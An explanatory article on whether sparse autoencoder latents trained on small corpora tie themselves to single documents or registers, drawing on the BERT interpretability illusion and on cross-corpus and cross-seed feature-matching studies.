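# Do sparse autoencoder latents specialise to single documents or registers when trained on small corpora, and how can one tell?

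## How a sparse autoencoder works and why a small corpus could tie a latent to one document

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a latent, is active on some pieces of text and inactive on most. A researcher looks at the text that activates a latent and gives the latent a name, such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms". People rely on these names to explain a model's behaviour, audit it for hidden biases or look for patterns in a body of text.

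The names are harder to trust when the SAE has seen only a few documents. Suppose a collection contains one lease, and a latent fires on every passage about tenants. The latent may be responding to the concept of a tenant or to that particular lease.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which depends on the token and the text around it. The individual numbers, called neurons, rarely have one meaning each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, so a feature corresponds to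 a direction in activation space rather than to its own neuron. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E has one row of weights per latent, and c holds one number per latent that sets how easily it becomes active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. D has one column per latent, a vector of length 1 that gives the latent's direction. The vector b is the same for every token. A reconstruction is therefore b plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions.

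The number of latents is called the dictionary size, and it is usually much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a design with fewer parameters, in which the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so each latent uses the same vector for detection and reconstruction.

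Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a sparsity term, an SAE could memorise its training data and reconstruct it without separating anything meaningful. The penalty restrains how much activates at once, but it doesn't set a minimum number of texts on which each latent must activate.

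TopK, the other common way to get sparsity, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values on each token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give both formulas in a short primer in *Position*. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE trained on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The SAE has 6,144 latents, of which at most 8 can fire on any token.

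Suppose, as a toy example, that each activation has two numbers and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Set b and c to zero and use the same vectors for the encoder. The activation (1.3, 1.5) then gives latent values of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. With k = 1, TopK keeps the 1.98 and rebuilds roughly (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of about 0.02, compared with 1.69 if it kept only the latent at (0, 1). With an L1 penalty at λ = 0.1, the latents at (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the vector exactly, but their total loss is 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the latent at (0.6, 0.8), including its small error. If many tokens contain the same combination, one latent for the combination gives a lower loss than separate latents for its parts.

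### How a latent gets its name

Training does not label latents with meanings, so researchers interpret them afterwards. They usually run the SAE over a body of text, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, set them beside passages on which it is inactive, and ask a person or a language model what the first group has in common.

Cunningham and colleagues also test the language model's description of a latent by having the model use its own description to predict the latent's values on further samples. The correlation between predicted and actual values is the auto-interpretability score. One latent, described as instances of the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55, while another, described as legal terms and court references, scored 0.19.

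In a small collection, a latent's strongest passages may all come from one document and so share a topic, layout, author, date and stock phrases. If the top twenty all come from a lease, then "duties of tenants", "numbered clauses" and "prose by this law firm" describe them equally well, and a language model asked to name the shared concept will probably pick the topic. The scoring step does little to separate these explanations if the further samples come from the same few documents. Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each context when they built their displays of example passages. This limits how far one passage can dominate, but it doesn't add variety to a collection of only 20 documents.

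Published lists of latents contain the same ambiguity. Peng and colleagues list a latent labelled "North Dakota or its communities" from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress. That label would fit a latent that responds to any speaker's mention of the state, or one that responds to the way a handful of members from North Dakota talk.

A *semantic latent* fires on a concept across documents, registers and formats. A *register latent* fires across many unrelated documents that share a format or a register, meaning a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as legal drafting or chat. A *document artefact* fires because of the formatting, wording or origin of one text or source, whatever concept its label names.

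Firing in only one document does not show which of these a latent is. The lease may be the only text in the collection that mentions tenants, in which case even a sound semantic latent would fire only there. This is common in small collections. If a concept appears in one document in a hundred, the probability that a random set of 20 documents lacks it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. When the set does contain the concept, it appears in exactly one document about 91% of the time. Even a good latent for a rare concept can therefore be expected to fire in only one document.

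The lease may also be the only text with numbered clauses and capitalised defined terms. A latent that responds to this format might fire on any contract, or only on contracts from the same template, and one cannot tell which from a collection with only one contract.

The remaining possibility is that the SAE has fitted the lease's particular activations. The latent's direction then reflects where this text's tokens happen to lie in activation space, which depends on a mixture of subject, layout, names and phrasing that no other text will repeat. A new lease might not activate the latent, even if it is also about tenants and has numbered clauses. Distinguishing these explanations requires held-out documents, including some where the concept appears without the format or vice versa.

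### The incentive to spend a latent on a document

The loss function gives an SAE a reason to fit a document in this way. What follows is a derivation, not a finding about trained SAEs. Write the activation of token t in some document as

x_t = μ + o + r_t

where μ is the mean over the whole corpus, o is the document's offset (how far its own mean lies from μ), and r_t is the remainder, which averages zero within the document. Let b equal μ, and suppose that no latent is active yet. Over the document's n tokens the squared error is

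Σ‖o + r_t‖² = n‖o‖² + Σ‖r_t‖²

The cross term vanishes because the remainders sum to zero. Adding a latent that points along o and fires with strength ‖o‖ on every token of the document supplies the offset and reduces the error by n‖o‖². For example, with an offset of (3, 0) and four tokens whose remainders are (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the error drops from 40 to 4, a reduction of n‖o‖² = 4 × 9 = 36.

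This requires one latent to be active on every token of the document. Under the L1 penalty, the best activation strength is slightly below ‖o‖, at ‖o‖ − λ/2, and the net reduction in loss is n(‖o‖ − λ/2)², which is positive for any offset longer than λ/2. Under TopK, the latent takes up one of the k slots on each of those tokens.

An SAE could also build the offsets from shared parts, such as one latent for legal prose and another for American spelling. This would be more informative, but it needs several active latents per token instead of one dedicated latent. Dedicated latents also take up little of the dictionary. With 20 documents and 16,384 latents, one per document uses about 0.12% of it.

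With a million documents, each document cannot have its own latent, because there are 61 documents for every latent. A latent specific to one document of average length would also be useful on only a millionth of the tokens. The latents therefore have to represent directions that many documents share.

Registers are different because there are few of them. Each document's offset is the sum of a part shared across its register and a part specific to the document. If the corpus has ten registers, ten latents can supply the shared parts, and each is useful on about a tenth of the tokens, however many documents the corpus holds. On this reasoning, a sparse autoencoder trained on a larger corpus should learn fewer latents for single documents but still learn latents for registers.

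Real models do have document offsets. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split activations into a global mean, an average for each position, an average for each passage and a residual. The passage averages form clusters that correspond to documents or topics. In GPT-2, on a collection of web pages, the average cosine similarity was 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them. The contrast was weaker for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, where the figures were 0.60 and 0.47. Cosine similarity measures only the direction of the offsets, but the saving in the derivation depends on their length. Song and Zhong also report that the residual, which carries information about the particular token, is not negligible.

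*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also measures this dependence. It finds that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, whereas the standard SAE loss treats tokens as independent. A document of 10,000 tokens is therefore worth far fewer than 10,000 independent samples. The offset alone may explain much less than 80% of the variance, because 500 vectors can capture far more than a single average.

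*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training term that pushes some latents to take similar values on tokens of the same sequence and discourages similarity between different samples. The aim is to capture meaning that persists through a passage, but on a corpus of 20 documents the term would also seem to reward a latent that merely identified the document.

### When the incentive fails

The derivation assumes that the encoder can distinguish the document's tokens from all others. Each latent has one row of weights and one threshold, so it must separate them with a single flat boundary in activation space. It can do this when the offset is long compared with the scatter of the remainders. Separation is harder for tokens such as a full stop or the word "the", whose activations may look alike in every text. A latent that fires on only half the document's tokens saves about half as much,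 and one that fires on other documents adds error there. How well different corpora separate in activation space has to be measured.

If k is 8, a document latent must also reduce the error on a token by more than the latent it displaces, and a latent for the token's meaning may well reduce it more. The document latent reduces the error less if latents for topic or register already account for part of the offset.

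Training also has to find this solution, and one common technique could help. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had stopped firing and pointed each one at an activation from the training data, with a higher chance of picking activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. On a small corpus, the same procedure would point spare latents at whichever document the SAE reconstructs worst. This is an inference, because their own SAE was trained on billions of activations, where no single document could matter much.

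If the corpus is small enough, a latent could also specialise to a single token's activation rather than to a whole document. Twenty documents of 1,000 tokens yield 20,000 activations, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has nearly one for each.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of switch in a toy network that had to represent 10,000 features in two hidden dimensions. The network arranged the training examples in a polygon when there were few of them, but with many examples it arranged five of the features instead and largely ignored the rest. In a follow-up published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn found that the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, although the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn also found that one example repeated five times in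 a training set of 30,000 could take the place of a feature. The tokens of a document are a little like such repeats because they all contain the same offset. But the toy network is the opposite of an SAE in the two respects that matter most here: its hidden layer is far smaller than its input, and it has no sparsity penalty.

### Few documents and few tokens

In early work on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that standard dictionary learning methods had "significant issues with overfitting". They turned to the SAE, which they considered a weaker algorithm, partly because it could handle very large datasets. They also worried that stronger methods might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

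The researchers found that more training data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret, but this was a subjective impression and not direct evidence about latents tied to single documents. Their final dataset had about 8 billion activations from 40 million contexts. They took 250 tokens from each context and shuffled them so that every batch mixed many texts. They advised against repeating data, and listed repeated passes and too many tokens per context among the factors affecting how many latents go dead.

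More recent measurements soften the advice on repetition. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of unique activations. For an SAE of about 16,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B, quality levelled off at 20 to 40 million unique activations. When training used 1.28 billion activations in total, 64 passes over 20 million did almost as well as using only fresh data. Much smaller pools reduced quality. With a training total of 128 million, an SAE trained on a pool of 1 million explained 58% of the variance in held-out activations, compared with 64% without repetition. Extra passes help the SAE fit features already in the pool, but they can't add features missing from it.

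The main experiments sampled text from FineWeb, a very large collection of web pages, so 20 million is not necessarily a safe size for every corpus. If samples were independent, a feature that occurs with probability p would be absent from a pool of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. Koriagin and colleagues note that activations in context are correlated, so they use the formula to motivate their experiment, not as a guarantee. If a concept is present throughout some documents and absent from the rest, the effective exponent is closer to the number of documents than to the number of tokens.

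Cutting the number of tokens therefore tests something different from cutting the number of documents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) kept as little as 1% of the activations from a continuing stream of web text, which leaves few tokens but many sources. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on about 7 million activations from 10,000 texts. A concept found in one text in a hundred would appear in about a hundred of those texts, so an SAE would have examples from many documents to generalise from.

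Twenty long books could supply 20 million tokens, easily enough to pass a check based on token count. That many tokens would make it much harder for latents to store single activations. But training would reward tying a latent to one book as strongly as before, since each book would still make up about a twentieth of the data.

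## A BERT neuron that seems to mean something different in each corpus

Researchers found this problem in ordinary neurons before SAEs came into use for language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers tried to name its neurons by reading the sentences that activated each one most strongly. Many neurons had a clear theme, but the theme often changed when the researchers ran the same model on a different collection of text.

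The main example is neuron 221. Among 164,246 Quora questions, the ones that activate it most are about what songs mean, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among 58,645 Wikipedia passages, the top ones open with a date, such as 16 June 2006 for talks about a football stadium and 15 September 1940 for an air battle. In a sample of novels, the top sentences describe characters taking things out of pockets and bags, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably label the neuron "meanings of songs".

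### A blind comparison with random directions

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT places a marker token at the start of its input, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used that token's final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers with one per neuron, as the sentence's embedding. They ranked the sentences in each corpus by the value of a chosen neuron and kept the top ten. They did the same for random directions, ranking sentences by the dot product of the embedding with a random vector. As a baseline, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random.

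Two annotators noted any property that the sentences in each set shared, whether a subject, a phrase or something structural such as length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 neuron sets (80%), 27 of 33 random-direction sets (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The samples are small, but the 95% intervals for neurons (about 61% to 91%) and random sentences (about 6% to 31%) are still far apart.

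The top sentences for random directions had a theme as often as those for neurons did, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. A clear theme in a unit's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents anything in particular. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this result.

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This figure is less reliable than the others because it is probably based on far fewer than 25 neurons. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 neuron sets, so the annotators can't have examined 25 neurons in all four corpora.

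### Corpora occupy different regions of activation space

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the changing themes to three sources, the first of which is the corpora. They trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding, and it did so with high accuracy. An SAE latent could in principle draw the same boundary by firing on Quora questions but not on text from novels. However, the classifier learned from corpus labels, which SAE training doesn't use.

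Sentences can be grouped by domain without labels. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) grouped 10,000 sentences from five domains using only their embeddings, and with five groups, the results matched the domains with up to 87.7% accuracy. Models like BERT did better than models that read text only from left to right, which are the kind most SAE research now uses.

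The differences between corpora also go beyond subject matter. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, fine-tuned a small language model to identify the source of a text. It reached 98.25% accuracy on six sources that included computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. It also reached 74.8% on three collections filtered from the same web crawl, where guessing would give 33.3%. On two of those collections it scored about 87%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, bullet points and list numbers cut the model's score to 72%, so formatting accounted for only part of the difference. Because Mansour and Heckel trained their model for this task, the result shows that the texts differ, but not that an ordinary model's activations separate them equally well.

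All three experiments separate whole sources. Two documents from the same source, such as two leases from one law firm, would be much harder to tell apart. The passage clusters that Song and Zhong found in GPT-2 are more direct evidence about single documents.

Combining the corpora before choosing examples would not have solved the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in one corpus with its top ten in another, the two ranges overlapped 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus scored above every top sentence from the other, so a top-ten list from the combined corpora would have come entirely from one of them and had a single, misleadingly consistent theme.

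### Why every corpus yields a theme

The separate regions explain why the themes differ between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues say each corpus has a theme at all because BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. Questions about songs lie near (2, 5) and questions about jobs near (0, 5), while Wikipedia sentences about dated events lie near (2, −5) and those about rivers near (0, −5). Ranking by the first coordinate puts songs at the top of one corpus and dated events at the top of the other, although the coordinate represents neither. Almost any other direction would also show a theme, because some cluster of similar sentences would lie at its far end.

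To test this, the researchers measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus and to the other top sentences. If a theme comes from one tight cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a theme and 0.010 for sets without (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but an overlap of 0.026 seems too small to justify the paper's conclusion that the themes arise "primarily" from local clusters.

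A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the top-ten places across all neurons. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The three sentences that appeared most often all have stray or doubled quotation marks around a title or phrase. So do the published song questions for neuron 221, so its "song" theme may be partly due to punctuation. But outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the themes still changed between corpora when the researchers left out the furthest 1%, and even the furthest 10%.

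The third source is the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions, so some of the themes evidently depended on the annotator.

### Concepts that survive a change of corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues do not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless. They distinguish three ways in which the model could represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.
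- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but one that works only in the region where a particular corpus lies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept steadily becomes more common.

Labelling a neuron from one corpus cannot show whether the concept is global or dataset-level. To estimate how common each kind is, the researchers used words as stand-ins for concepts. They split each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a word appeared in each group. They called the trend monotonic if the count consistently rose or consistently fell across the five groups. They did this for 915 tokens (mostly whole words) that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus.

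| Corpora with a monotonic trend | Share of neuron–word pairs | Share with the same direction in each corpus |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | (one corpus only) |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 5.9–10.7% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 2.4–3.7% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The ranges cover the different choices of corpora, and the last column adds the paper's separate figures for rising and falling trends. Chance would produce a monotonic trend in one corpus for 1.7% of pairs, so most of the single-corpus trends are real. Only about 6% of these trends hold in the same direction in all four corpora. The two Wikipedia corpora agree with each other more than any other two corpora do, as one would expect if trends depend on the kind of text.

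The drop probably makes global concepts look rarer than they are. A word that appears 100 times in a corpus has only about 20 appearances per group, so random variation can easily hide a weak but real trend in one of the four corpora. Coincidence also can't explain so many pairs agreeing in all four. If trends in the corpora were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would agree in all four, but about 25 times as many do (1.6%, or roughly 11,000 pairs).

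The words whose trends most often hold across all four corpora are mainly punctuation marks and grammatical words. The quotation mark comes first, with 125 neurons, followed by "can", "is" and "are". Subject-specific words were less likely to appear because a word qualified only if it was fairly common in novels, questions and encyclopaedia text.

### How far this applies to SAE latents

A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so it has ten top-ranked sentences in any corpus, even an irrelevant one, whereas an SAE latent may not fire in a corpus that lacks its concept. SAE training also selects directions that give a sparse reconstruction, which random directions don't. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compared SAEs with the original units of two language models on five datasets and found that SAE latents separated concepts better. Bricken and colleagues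 had a rater score examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if the rater sees just its top examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

The BERT result is a reason to test latents on several corpora, but it does not show that they would fail. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a related problem with sparse latents. Their descriptions are often too broad, covering many passages where the latent doesn't fire as well as those where it does. This gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

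*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of how a narrow corpus causes this. Suppose a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello". The latent's description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on further text from that corpus. In an informal check, the descriptions were near-perfect for about half of the latents and too broad, to varying degrees, for the rest.

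More recent studies have compared latents across kinds of text, with mixed results. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found some latents that helped to identify machine-written text in many domains and others that worked only in particular ones, which loosely parallels the distinction between global and dataset-level concepts. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a latent associated with unsupported statements in a model's answers and found that its top examples in a second corpus fitted the same description. This result is encouraging but covers only one latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that latents for whether a question can be answered varied a great deal between datasets.

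Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, kept the meaning fixed and changed the language and script. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At a late layer of Gemma-3-27B, these latents failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian versions in Latin script and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so some of these latents may have fired earlier in it. The comparison also favours English, because the English paraphrases reword the sentences that Karne used to select the latents. Even so, the two Serbian versions differ only in their alphabet, and nothing in the labels suggested that this would matter. Unlike neuron 221, which fired on a new theme, these latents failed by not firing.

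Jiang, Sun and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the BERT experiment in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They applied an SAE trained on chat conversations, with labels also based on chat, to 1,000 documents from each of three sources: the Pile (a broad mixture of text), biology abstracts, and replies written by GPT-5. A language model judged whether each document had the property named in a latent's label. The researchers computed an F1 score, which is high only if the latent fires on most documents with the property and few without it. The scores had a similar spread in all three sources, and they concluded that latents are "fairly robust" to a change of domain.

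This result is more encouraging than the BERT study's, but the choice of latents limits what it shows. For each source, the researchers sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of its documents. A latent tied to some habit of chat conversations would rarely fire on biology abstracts, so it would not be sampled there. A similar spread of scores across sources also doesn't show that any one latent kept its meaning, since the latents sampled from the Pile may differ from those sampled from the abstracts.

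## The same language model, with SAEs trained on different corpora

The BERT study kept the neurons fixed and changed the text. One can instead test how a corpus affects SAE latents by keeping the language model fixed, training a separate SAE on each corpus and comparing their latents. If SAEs recover features that the model itself uses, SAEs trained on two different corpora should learn mostly the same latents, at least for concepts that occur in both. A latent tied to one document or register should appear in only one of the two SAEs.

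### Matching latents by direction

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so latent 500 of one SAE has nothing to do with latent 500 of another. Researchers pair them by direction instead, a procedure called feature matching. If latent i of the first SAE has the decoder direction a_i and latent j of the second has b_j, their cosine similarity is

s_ij = (a_i · b_j) / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_j‖)

A value of 1 means that the two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

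*Best match* pairs each latent of the first SAE with the most similar latent of the second, even if that latent already has a partner. *One-to-one matching* allows each latent only one partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. In both methods, a latent counts as matched only if its similarity to its partner reaches a threshold.

Suppose the first SAE has the directions a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and the second has b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and b₃ = (0, 0, 1). Their similarities are:

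| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.7, best match pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, so all three latents of the first SAE have a match. One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because this gives a total similarity of 2.56, compared with 1.94 if a₂ is paired with b₁. The similarity of a₂ and b₂ is only 0.60, so two of the three latents match. The best-match result can also depend on which SAE one starts from. If one starts from the second SAE, b₂ has no match, so the result is again two out of three.

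Feature splitting can produce this pattern. For example, a₁ might fire only on tenants in leases and a₂ only on tenants in news reports, while b₁ fires on both.

Most of the experiments below use a similarity threshold of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, two random directions almost always have a similarity between −0.15 and 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The threshold is still loose, because two perpendicular latents would both match a third one halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.71.

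### GPT-2 small on four corpora

Seonglae Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small and compared them by best match at a threshold of 0.7. The corpora were the Pile, OpenWebText and RedPajama (both web text), and TinyStories, a large set of simple children's stories written by language models. In the basic setup, the SAE read layer 8 and had 12,288 latents, with 16 active on each token. Cho then varied one setting at a time, including the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights.

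| Difference between the two SAEs | Matched latents |
|---|---|
| Corpus: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6.21% |
| Corpus: TinyStories or the Pile | 11.48% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15.45% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 23.56% |
| Corpus: the Pile or RedPajama | 29.48% |
| Number of active latents per token | 33.06–55.51% |
| Type of SAE | 42.80–60.20% |
| Random seed | 54.85% and 55.65% |

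The last three rows compare SAEs trained on the same corpus, either OpenWebText or TinyStories. Every change of corpus left fewer matches than any of the changes in these three rows. The Pile and RedPajama SAEs had the same seed, so they should have started from identical weights, but they had about half as many matches as two SAEs that started from different weights and trained on the same text.

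The experiment covers one layer of one small model, with only one SAE for some of the corpora. It reports one percentage per pair of corpora, although best match can give a different percentage in each direction. Cho warns that best match may overstate the overlap, and it does so in the comparisons between dictionary sizes. On OpenWebText, 25.56% of the latents in the 12,288-latent SAE (about 3,141) had a match in a 3,072-latent SAE, but only about 2,741 of the smaller SAE's latents had a match in the larger one. One-to-one matching would therefore leave at least 400 of the 3,141 unmatched.

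The low figures for TinyStories are not very surprising, because children's stories contain hardly any computer code or court citations for an SAE to learn from. TinyStories has a narrow register but contains many separate stories, so these figures are better evidence about registers than about single documents.

In a follow-up comment, Cho tested how well each SAE reconstructed activations from the other corpora, using 10,000 sequences from each. SAEs trained on web text reconstructed other web text fairly well, with explained variance close to 1. SAEs trained on TinyStories reconstructed the other corpora poorly. Cho concluded that latents from different corpora can combine to give similar reconstructions even when they do not match one by one.

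That conclusion is plausible, but an SAE can lose a lot of quality while its explained variance stays close to 1. Even when an SAE trained on one web corpus was tested on another, its squared error and the damage to the language model's predictions were both two to three times as high as on its own corpus. For example, an SAE that left 1% of the variance unexplained on its own corpus and 3% on another would still have an explained variance of 0.97 on the second. Some of the mismatch may also come from unfinished training, since Cho found that only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens.

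### How much changes with the seed alone

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of the seed by training pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

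These figures are lower than Cho's 55% partly because the dictionaries were larger and the definition of a match was stricter. Paulo and Belrose matched latents one-to-one, first by decoder directions and then by encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Latents with the same partner in both had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest. The shared fraction was essentially unchanged when each latent was instead matched to its most similar counterpart, even if another latent had the same match, so the double counting in Cho's results may matter less when both dictionaries are the same size.

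Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Cho found the same effect of dictionary size on OpenWebText: 83% of latents matched across seeds with 3,072 latents, 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288. To interpret the overlap between SAEs trained on two different corpora, one therefore needs the overlap between seeds for the same model, dictionary size and amount of training.

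Unmatched latents can have good labels. Paulo and Belrose list three from Pythia, chosen because the label worked well in one SAE and the nearest partner's label worked badly in the other. One fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, another on words typical of formal legal prose, and the third on abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations. Using these labels, a language model distinguished passages where the latent fired from those where it did not with 85% to 91% accuracy. All three look like register latents, yet the second SAE had no counterpart for any of them, although it was trained on exactly the same text. A missing match is therefore weak evidence against a latent, though three hand-picked cases cannot show whether register latents are less stable than others.

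Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, and report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. They measure the average similarity after one-to-one matching, which is not comparable with a percentage of matched latents. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other 40% had 0.5, the average would be 0.80 but only 60% of the latents would match.

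They also adapt a theorem under which two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same directions. Both SAEs have to reconstruct the data perfectly, no two sparse combinations of latents may produce the same activation, and the data must cover enough combinations. With m latents, k of them active at a time, the set of examples in the theorem has size

n = k · C(m, k)²

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. For 16 latents with 3 active, n is 940,800. For the 12,288 latents and 16 active ones in Cho's setup, it is more than 10¹⁰⁵. This amount is sufficient but not necessary, since the researchers' TopK SAEs recovered 16 artificial features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples. Still, the theorem gives no assurance about SAEs trained on a small corpus.

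### Different axes for the same space

If a latent fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed what it represents, or it may have divided the same part of activation space in another way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these apart by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7:

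p = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A latent counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Matching used each latent's best match, but one-to-one matching produced nearly the same set of matched latents. With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

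The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to the surface form of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions but in only 11% of those for stable latents. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Rarity can't explain every failure to match, because in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the latents that all nine SAEs shared.

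Individual unstable latents did not recur across SAEs, but the region they occupied did. In each SAE, their directions were concentrated in a part of activation space with an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the whole, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main dimensions of this region in one SAE also closely approximated the unstable latents of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often learn the same region but represent it with different axes.

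For example, suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). Both sets are perpendicular axes for the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between them is 0.67, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. The two SAEs would not be interchangeable, because latent values cannot be negative, but neither has a latent outside the space that the other covers.

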